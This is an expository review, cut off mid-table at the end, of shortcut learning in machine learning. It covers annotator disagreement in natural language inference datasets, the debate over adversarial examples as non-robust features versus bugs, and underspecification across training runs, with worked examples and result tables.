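Some causes of disagreement are in the text and others in the task. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and sorted the likely causes into ten categories under three headings. These are some of their examples, with the premises shortened:

| Likely cause | Premise | Hypothesis | Votes for entailment / neutral / contradiction |
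|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentence meaning:** probable but not certain | Someone calls a thing absurd, and Sir James nods | Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| **Guidelines:** same person or not | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, the Mughal Prime Minister | Jahangir was Mughal Prime Minister | 24 / 45 / 31 |
| **Guidelines:** questions have no truth value | Where is art? | What is the place of virtue? | 1 / 59 / 40 |
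| **Annotator behaviour:** ignoring a small addition | 58% of a company's beds are empty | 58% are empty, said the report | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| **Annotator behaviour:** high word overlap | It sounds convincing in the mouths of the townsfolk | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing | 68 / 27 / 5 |

About two thirds of the causes they identified concerned sentence meaning, a fifth the guidelines, and the rest annotator behaviour. Annotators can still agree when a cause of disagreement is present, as in the pair about the report.

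Zaenen's approach could have prevented the guideline cases. SNLI's rule that both sentences describe one scene was a step in that direction, but it doesn't settle how many people held the office of Mughal Prime Minister. In their position paper *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) treat guideline cases as flaws in task design that clearer instructions can usually fix. They regard ambiguity in the text itself as real variation that instructions can't remove.

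Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that some annotators take the same shortcut as BERT does on HANS, answering "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words (last row of the table). They think this habit may partly explain what McCoy and colleagues found. If so, a model that learned the overlap rule learned it partly from its annotators. Jayaweera and Dorr class the habit as a probable error rather than a legitimate reading. The habit can't explain much, though, because Jiang and de Marneffe found only eight such cases in their sample.

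### Separating mistakes from opinions

A minority label could be a defensible reading or a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to tell these apart by asking annotators to check their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

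By this standard, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the pairs were errors. For 37.6% of the pairs, at least one annotator did not stand by something they had written. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.35 at first. Excluding labels that annotators rejected from their own work raised it to 0.50. Keeping only labels that the other annotators approved instead raised it to 0.69.

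Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore error, at least among pairs selected for low agreement. The rise to 0.69 is less impressive than it seems, however, because removing answers that the other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement. Annotators may also have abandoned a reasonable reading after seeing three colleagues disagree. In one pair, the premise says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as five or six cents, and the hypothesis says that it can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had called this a contradiction later withdrew the label, but two of the other three thought the explanation for it made sense, so whether the label is a mistake depends on whose judgment counts.

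The pairs still had an average of 1.50 acceptable labels each after self-checking and 1.28 after peer-checking. The annotators were the first author and master's students in computational linguistics. They are close to the specialists Manning wanted to exclude, and even they did not agree on one answer for every pair. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement with error, and uses this dataset's two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ.

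People can also disagree about labels while agreeing about the text. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, by the kind of reasoning they used. In one pair about an author's hunches, the hypothesis said that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators pointed out that the premise doesn't address this, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They seem to have read the sentences the same way but differed about what the labels mean, which better instructions might have prevented.

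### How far meaning can take a model

Disagreement limits the score that a model can get by understanding the text. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 80% of the items in a dataset and split 60 to 40 on the other 20%. Suppose also that the test label for each item comes from one annotator picked at random. A model that uses only the meaning of the text can do no better than to give the unanimous answer where there is one and the more popular answer elsewhere. Its expected agreement with the labels is:

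$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.92$$

On a test of 10,000 items, luck would typically shift this score by only about 0.2 percentage points. A model that reliably scored 95% would need some information about which annotator labelled an item or how the label came about. For instance, a cue that revealed the chosen label for three quarters of the split items would be enough, because $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.95$. This model is better by the usual measure than one that only understands the text, but its extra three points come entirely from a shortcut.

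The limit depends on how the dataset's makers produce the labels. If each label is the majority vote of five random annotators, the more popular answer wins for about 68% of the split items, and the limit rises to 93.7%. With 100 annotators per item, the limit is above 99%. A model therefore gains the most from learning about annotators when each label comes from one person, as most of SNLI's training labels do.

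Real annotators differ in ways a model could use. Hong and colleagues found that the four people who labelled the VariErr pairs chose neutral at rates ranging from 44% to nearly 60%. A model that could tell them apart would have a better chance of predicting their labels on contested pairs. This is consistent with Geva and colleagues' finding that BERT did slightly better on MNLI when given the identity of each example's writer.

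Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested BERT on the pairs they had re-rated, after removing those pairs from its training data. BERT matched the original MNLI labels on 81.8% of the pairs, while the majority judgment of the new raters matched them on only 70.7%. For SNLI the figures were 89.0% and 79.0%. A model that agrees with the original labels more often than a new panel of readers does may well have learned something about how those labels were made. This is weak evidence, because there were at most 100 pairs per dataset and the researchers converted slider positions into labels by cutting the scale into thirds, which could account for some of the raters' mismatches.

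### Is the task ill-defined?

In *Distributed NLI*, Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) argue that the conventional goal of NLI "may have a risk of ill-definition" because people cannot reach a consensus on some pairs. They also reject a stricter definition, which would produce a single answer only by giving up the natural judgments that the task was supposed to capture.

This argument seems right for the contested pairs. When half of the readers accept a hypothesis and half don't, a model that picks the "wrong" label has failed only to guess which label got more votes. The fault in those cases lies with whoever decided to record one answer. Dataset makers had some warning, since each development pair in MNLI, for example, came with five labels that showed any three-to-two split.

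However, this argument is weak as a general diagnosis of shortcut learning, partly because most pairs have a reasonably clear answer. Four fifths of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs had no substantial second group of annotators who gave a different answer. The high rates of disagreement in ChaosNLI and VariErr come from the pairs that annotators agreed on least, and even there some of the disagreement was due to annotator error.

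The more serious problem is that disagreement doesn't explain why the hypothesis alone predicts the label. If anything, disagreement should make labels harder to predict from any input. FastText relied on words that often appeared with certain labels, and many of those labels are not in dispute. Everyone would agree that "Nobody is outside" contradicts a premise about children playing in a park. Even if Zaenen's side had won and every annotator had worked from a precise definition of entailment, that pair would have the same label, and "nobody" would still predict it. The artifact comes from how workers chose to write contradictions, not from how anyone defines them.

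The task can also be underspecified when annotators agree on the label. Hong and colleagues found that when all four annotators in VariErr gave the same label, about a quarter of the pairs of explanations still relied on different kinds of reasoning. In LiveNLI, the share was more than a third. One reader may go by the wording and another by knowledge of the world. So even a unanimous label doesn't determine how a model should reach it.

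### Predicting the spread of opinion

Because a single label misrepresents pairs that people disagree about, several of these researchers want models to predict the whole distribution of human answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proposed evaluating models this way, and Nie and colleagues argued for the same thing. Zhou and colleagues made predicting the distribution a task and tried four ways to get better distributions from ordinary classifiers. One, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same trained network many times with random parts switched off and averages the predictions. All four clearly beat the classifier's usual probabilities, but the best results were still far below the estimated human level.

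This works only if the targets are clean. Otherwise the model is rewarded for predicting mistakes. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 ChaosNLI items by hand for labels that would be wrong in almost any setting. Only four items had more than ten such labels out of 100, and none had more than sixteen. Annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study rejected a larger share of their own annotations, so the error rate seems to depend on how strictly one defines error.

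The meaning of a distribution is also unclear. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the 63 votes for entailment in the Sir James example could reflect one shared judgment, that someone who nods probably agrees. In other cases, the votes come from people who are each certain but have read the sentence differently. They therefore also tested models that predict which labels are plausible, without percentages. Jayaweera and Dorr go further, proposing that a system first detect an ambiguity, then write out the possible readings and judge each one separately. For example, "John likes Mary" contradicts "John doesn't know Mary" on the usual reading, but not if Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from afar. They note that no existing system distinguishes such ambiguities from other sources of disagreement.

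A model that predicts label distributions gains less from guessing who labelled an item. In the worked example, it could answer "60 to 40" on every split item and match the target exactly. But it could still ignore the premise on many other items. If nearly all hypotheses containing "nobody" get nearly all their votes for contradiction, the word predicts the distribution as well as it predicted the label.

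## Adversarial examples and features that predict but that people cannot see

Anyone can see that the word "nobody" predicts a contradiction once someone has pointed it out, but image classifiers also use patterns that people can't see. Some researchers think these patterns are a real and useful part of the data. If they are right, this is the best argument that a model using strange cues is doing the task it was given.

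The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The changes are usually too small for people to notice. In a well-known case that Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a classifier labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after researchers added a faint pattern to the picture.

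Attackers find such patterns with the same optimization methods that developers use in training, where they adjust the model's weights until the loss on a fixed set of pictures is low. Attackers instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels, within a set limit, until the loss is low for some wrong label.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the same adversarial examples fool different models because the models have learned the same predictive features from the data. This would explain why a picture altered to fool one model often fools others, even ones with a different architecture and different training data. Many researchers had thought of adversarial examples as bugs, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. That view does not easily explain why models share these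 errors, since random flaws in each model should rarely coincide.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. They rescale each feature so that its average is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

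$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature points to the correct class and negative when it points to the wrong one. The formula averages this product over the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so it measures how well the feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs.

A useful feature is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if

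$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes that an attacker may make to the input, and "inf" selects the one most harmful to the feature. The feature passes if it still points to the correct class on average after the worst permitted change to each input.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second even with $\gamma = 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

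Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the labels of unaltered inputs. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. The usual way to make a model rely more on robust features is adversarial training, which alters each picture during training to fool the model and adjusts the model to classify the altered picture correctly.

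### Ten thousand weak cues

A feature can be both very predictive and very fragile if it combines many weak cues. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a mathematical example. To illustrate with specific numbers, suppose each data point has 10,000 inputs, and each input is 0.02 times the class ($+1$ or $-1$) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

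- **One input** has the same sign as the class with probability $\Phi(0.02) \approx 0.51$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is barely better than guessing.
- **The average of all the inputs** is still shifted by 0.02 towards the class, but averaging has divided the noise by $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, to 0.01. The average is therefore right with probability $\Phi(0.02/0.01) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.98$.
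- **Under attack**, every input moves by 0.04 against the class. The average is now centred 0.02 on the wrong side, so it is right with probability $\Phi(-2) \approx 0.02$.

The attack shifts each input by far less than the noise in that input, but it reverses the answer because all the shifts are in the same direction. After rescaling, the average has a usefulness of about 0.89 on ordinary examples and about $-0.89$ under attack.

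Tsipras and colleagues also include one robust input, which equals the class with, say, 95% probability and otherwise equals the opposite class. A change of 0.04 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$, so a classifier using only this input is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The most accurate classifier for ordinary examples combines it with the weak inputs and is about 99% accurate, but only about 10% accurate under attack. Maximizing ordinary accuracy and maximizing accuracy under attack therefore require different classifiers, and more training data would not change that. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with these probabilities, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack.

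This may not represent real pictures well. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. In the case it considers, the robust input already points to the wrong class. After the attack the weak inputs do too, so the wrong class really is more probable. By contrast, everyone who looks at a slightly altered picture of a panda still sees a panda.

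*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, partly because very similar pictures from different classes are rare in the test sets it examined. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a toy problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one. In such a case, the model did not need the fragile feature, so the training method is harder to excuse.

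### Training on altered pictures

To test whether real datasets contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues made altered versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and ships.

One version, the robustified dataset, was meant to contain only robust features. They made it in three steps:

1. They trained a network adversarially, so that it relied mostly on robust features.
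2. For each training picture, they took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the first picture.
3. They gave the result the first picture's label.

The random starting picture has no systematic relation to the label, so any features the robust network ignores should no longer predict anything. They also made a control dataset in the same way, using an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each dataset and tested them on the normal CIFAR-10 test pictures:

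| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5 that is spread evenly changes each value by less than 0.01.

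Ordinary training on the robustified pictures thus produced a moderately robust model. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is also a property of the dataset and not necessarily tied to standard training. This is evidence against blaming the learner alone. However, the robustified pictures came from an adversarially trained network, so the researchers had to change the training method before they could change the data.

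The other experiment removed the robust features as a source of correct answers. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a target label, and stored it under that label. Every label in the new dataset looks wrong to people, who might see an ordinary dog labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on these pictures.

They chose the targets at random in one dataset. In the other, each class always moved to the next one on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". The second dataset is the harder test because its robust features point to the wrong class. A network that learned what dogs look like to people would call new dogs "frog" and score close to zero on the normal test.

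| Training set | CIFAR-10 test | Restricted ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals. Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks had learned a lot from datasets whose labels all look wrong.

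Ilyas and colleagues also scored the fixed-target CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as correct for a dog. It got only 16.2%, so it had mostly relied on the invisible features rather than on what the pictures show. When they used a robust classifier to make the alterations, the result reversed, and the new network got 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. This is a good control because it shows that success on the true labels depends on what the alterations contain.

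The features also predict labels outside the original test set, so they are not quirks of it. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that differs somewhat from the original, the networks trained on fixed and random targets scored 44% and 55%, respectively. But both test sets come from the same larger collection of shrunken web photographs, so a quirk of that collection could appear in both, much as annotators' habits appeared across genres in MNLI.

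### A human phenomenon

Based on their findings, Ilyas and colleagues see adversarial examples as "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". The features these examples exploit are in the data and predict the label. They count as fragile only relative to a set of changes that people chose because the changes look small to them.

In a second mathematical example, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, wide in some directions and narrow in others. The best classifier measures distance relative to these widths, so a short step in a narrow direction counts as a large change. The limit on the attacker's changes, however, treats all directions alike. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the model's vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two measures and, for a given total variance, is smallest when the clouds are round.

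This is a strong argument against calling the model's behaviour a failure. Its developers trained it for accuracy, and the cues it learned make it more accurate on new pictures. If they wanted something other than accuracy, they didn't include it in the loss or the labels. Adversarial training, which forces the model to prefer features that people recognise, lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models may sometimes outscore people on benchmarks because the models use brittle features that people are insensitive to.

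The defence is a response to the objection that a model using incomprehensible cues must have fitted noise. It doesn't show that the cues are legitimate, because a feature only has to predict the label in the training distribution to count as useful, and every shortcut uses features that do. By this definition, "nobody" is a useful feature in SNLI, and so is location in the pictures of stars and moons.

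There are also practical reasons to want a model to ignore features that nobody can see. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that the fixed-target experiment implies a way to sabotage training. Someone could alter every training picture imperceptibly and leave all the labels correct, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. By symmetry with the original result, the trained classifier would then give normal pictures the saboteur's chosen wrong label about 43.7% of the time.

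### Adversarial bugs

Nakkiran was one of several researchers who commented on the paper in the online journal Distill. He mainly argues that some adversarial examples are bugs. He designed an attack to fool one classifier while ensuring that ten others, trained from different random starting points, still predict the correct label. The attack should therefore avoid any alteration that reflects a feature the models share.

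With a limit on the change to each pixel value, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 0.8%. A standard attack fooled the target 99.6% of the time and the new classifier 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with his own adversarial examples. The new network's accuracy was 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned nothing about the true classes from these alterations.

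He also constructed a dataset in which bugs arise without any plausible non-robust feature. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. But he trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The vulnerability came from the wrong labels and from training until the network had memorised them.

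*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that adversarial examples can be bugs and says the original paper was never meant to deny this. The original paper now has a footnote that allows for other causes and cites Nakkiran's adversarial examples, though its title still suggests otherwise. Engstrom and colleagues claim that fixing bugs won't be enough, because a bug-free model could still rely on useful features that an attacker can flip. They also say they did not mean to blame the dataset alone, since some architectures might be unable to learn the fragile features.

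How common are the two kinds? Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this by training four more copies of each attacked model from different random starts. If the copies respond to an altered picture almost as they did to the original, the alteration probably exploits a flaw in one particular model. If their predictions change about as much as they would between two normal pictures from the two classes, the alteration has probably changed a feature that all the models use. The table counts a successful attack as a bug if the copies' predictions changed by less than a tenth of that amount:

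| Largest change to a pixel value | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the weakest attacks that succeed are therefore bugs, and nearly all of the stronger ones use shared features. The exact percentages depend on the cutoff. If an attack counts as a bug only when it changes the copies' predictions by less than a hundredth of the normal amount, the figure in the top row falls to 23.1%.

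The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs among the weakest attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But an attacker still needed the same size of change to alter the shared features (0.38 on average, by the measure used in the robustified experiment). With adversarial training, the attacker needed 1.61. So a better optimiser can remove some of the bugs without changing which features the model relies on.

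Crawford and colleagues also cast doubt on the robustified dataset. When they repeated the experiment, a network trained on this dataset got 42.2% right under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% under attacks of up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network got 61.6% right under the stronger attack, though that attack is more than three times as large as any in the original table. Most of the successful attacks used shared features, so the network trained on the robustified dataset had apparently learned non-robust features from data that was supposed to lack them. They conclude that a model's features depend on how it processes the input as well as on the dataset. This weakens the original experiment as evidence that the data is to blame.

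### How separate the invisible features are

Other critics asked whether the relabelled datasets exclude everything that people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that in the random-target experiment, an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat" may also make it very slightly more cat-like in ways that people would recognise if the change were larger. The labels in that dataset are otherwise unrelated to what the pictures show, so a network could learn from this slight resemblance.

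To measure the effect, Goh trained a simple linear model on the random-target pictures using only ten features known to be robust. It scored 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test. A model trained the same way on the fixed-target pictures scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concludes that visible features explain a significant part of the random-target result, possibly more than his simple model could detect, but that he has no evidence of leakage in the fixed-target result. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-target dataset partly to deal with this problem. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the random-target result of 63.3%.

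Goh also showed, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that the formal definition lets in some odd features. For instance, a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Engstrom and colleagues admit that the definition is too loose but say the experiment is stricter, because an attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part. A network trained on fixed targets would then connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail the normal test. This seems to me to answer Goh's example, but it leaves the field without a good definition of useful, non-robust features.

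Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the pictures don't need to be altered. He trained a network on normal pictures with entirely wrong labels, and it still did well on the normal test. He regards the original experiments as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues give an example of how this could work. A mediocre classifier relies on green backgrounds and mistakes a horse on grass for a frog. A new network trained on this mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true. They say Wallace's result agrees with their view, because a network can pass the normal test only if the errors contain features that work on normal pictures. But anyone can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels does not by itself prove that the useful cues are invisible.

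The invisible features may also be small pieces of visible ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a network might respond to a tiny part of the pattern made by a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. People recognise the nose or whiskers, but the part means nothing to them by itself. If this explanation is right, a network that has learned only non-robust features should do better than chance on robustified test pictures, where only robust features are supposed to be informative. It should do no better than chance if the invisible features are quirks of the dataset unrelated to the visible ones.

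On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets scored 21–23% on most of the robustified test sets, compared with 10% for guessing. Networks trained with fixed targets, which rule out leakage, scored only 11–14% on CIFAR-10, but 22–24% on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, where guessing gets about 11%. The ImageNet result is reasonably good evidence that some of the fragile features overlap with visible ones, while the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence.

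These later studies also repeated the original relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with varying success:

| Study | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Nakkiran (two types of attack) | not tested | 23.7% and 33.2% |
| Springer and colleagues | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |

Every score is well above 10%, so the basic effect is real, but the results evidently depend a lot on the details of the attack. The fixed-target figure was much lower in the repetitions. In the first of Nakkiran's two versions, the network got 40.4% on the shifted labels, which means its predictions followed what the pictures show more often than the invisible alterations.

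### Knowledge or artefact

The philosopher Buckner thinks that the debate has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise, and that a feature that is useful, invisible to people and not a bug could still be an artefact. An artefact is a pattern that the processing method creates when it is applied to certain inputs. For example, a lens flare in a photograph carries real information about where the light was, but nothing in the scene looks like the flare, and its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light.

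Buckner also describes having visual migraines in Germany. The flickering light in one forest on a cycling route reliably brought them on, and they happened nowhere else in the country. The jagged shapes Buckner saw during the migraines perfectly predicted being in that forest on a sunny day, but they were not a feature of the forest.

But a feature isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't see it. Some animals, and a few people, have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in bird plumage that looks uniformly dark to everyone else. Those contrasts may matter in the bird's mating display. Buckner suggests that in some sciences, networks could similarly detect useful features that people can't. When the protein-folding system AlphaFold first beat the established methods, it may have relied on complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain. If such patterns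 resemble the fragile features in pictures, discarding every feature people can't understand would also discard knowledge.

Buckner connects this with an old puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", so the evidence alone can't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors make good predictions. This is some reason to trust the features that people find natural. But it doesn't show that other features are unreliable, particularly in a field like protein chemistry, where our ancestors had no need to make predictions.

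Buckner recommends separating artefacts from real features by finding out which design choices produce which features, and by checking whether the same feature turns up under very different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) carried out something close to the second check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained new networks in four ways on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, which had been made with classifiers trained on labels. One way was ordinary training with labels. The other three used pictures without labels, and trained the network to match two altered views of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. A simple linear classifier then predicted the labels from what each network had learned.

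Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with normal pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios. It was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones, which did well only in ordinary training. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The researchers therefore call the non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they work only within one way of training.

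By Buckner's standard, this is evidence that the features are partly artefacts of training with labels, but they may still be useful for the task. Li and colleagues count a feature as useful only if it helps under every training method, which is a much stricter requirement than predicting labels. A network that learns to fill in missing patches gains little from a faint pattern that only helps separate cats from dogs. The robust features also gave little protection against a stronger attack. When each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, a network trained with labels on robustified pictures got 3.5% right, and one trained by matching views got 0.2%.

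Buckner's remaining test is whether changing the feature changes anything else. Treating the migraine, for example, would not alter the forest. If chemists could use the patterns that AlphaFold detects to make a protein fold in a chosen way, those patterns would be more than artefacts. The test is less helpful for photographs, because editing a picture of a dog doesn't change the dog, whether the edit alters a faint pattern or paints over the ears.

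## Why a learner picks one cue when the data allow several

Two models trained on the same examples can rely on different cues, as BERT and RoBERTa did with MNLI. The learner, meaning a model's design and training procedure, therefore has some influence over which cue the model uses. Whether this makes the learner responsible for a shortcut depends on what the training data rewarded.

### Conflict, tie and waste

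Suppose a label is +1 for half of the examples and −1 for the other half. Each input contains a core cue and a shortcut, which are also +1 or −1. For a given label, whether one cue is right does not depend on whether the other is. Here are three versions of this problem:

| Case | Core cue is right | Shortcut is right | Best possible accuracy | Most accurate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 80% | 90% | 90% | Follow the shortcut |
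| Tie | 100% | 100% | 100% | Follow either cue, or both |
| Waste | 100% | 90% | 100% | Follow the core cue |

In the conflict case, the cues disagree on 26% of examples. The shortcut is right on 18% and the core cue on only 8%, so the most accurate rule sides with the shortcut every time. The ideal model would still use the core cue $c$ to adjust its confidence in the shortcut $s$:

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1)}{P(y=-1)} = 1.39\,c + 2.20\,s$$

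A perfect learner would be 97% confident when the cues agree and 69% confident when they don't, but it would never go against the shortcut, even if the developers wanted it to use the core cue. Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar example of conflict between the best prediction and the developers' intent, in which an effect of the target predicts it better than the target's cause does. The invisible features in CIFAR-10 may be another example, since adversarial training made networks rely on them less but also lowered ordinary accuracy.

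In the tie, the two cues are identical in every example, so the data give no reason to choose between them.

The waste case reflects worst on the learner, because the core cue is always right and the shortcut adds no information. A model that follows the shortcut loses ten points of accuracy on a test from the same distribution as its training data, so it fails by the standard its developers trained it to meet.

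### Many equally good models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, separates conflicts from ties. Its examples of conflicts include a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the pictures did not show, so the most accurate model for those pictures had to use the ink, but a classifier used to help make the diagnosis can't count on the ink being there.

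Their main subject is underspecification, which resembles the tie and matters because the equally good models can behave differently elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a rate of 0.2, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. But the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. When the researchers fitted such a model by gradient descent, their starting guess for $D$ determined which forecast they got. The data were accurate and the equations were correct, but the fit lacked outside information, such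 as how long patients stay infectious.

The researchers reason that if conflicts explained every failure, two models trained in the same way should have the same defects. To check this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the large photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a weak predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

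They also studied networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, which relied to varying degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests the doctors had ordered. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time stamps did just as well on the same-distribution test. This is what one would expect in a tie, where another cue is as good as the one avoided. In a conflict, avoiding the shortcut necessarily lowers accuracy.

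Variation between runs is good evidence that several models fit the data. A lack of variation is harder to interpret, because a learner strongly biased toward one shortcut could learn it in every run, even when other cues fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of models a training procedure could return.

### A hundred runs of BERT

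The clearest evidence on language comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained network. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. They then tested each run on HANS, the set of sentence pairs on which answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap is right half of the time:

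| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, overlap rule right | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, overlap rule wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – added prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% |

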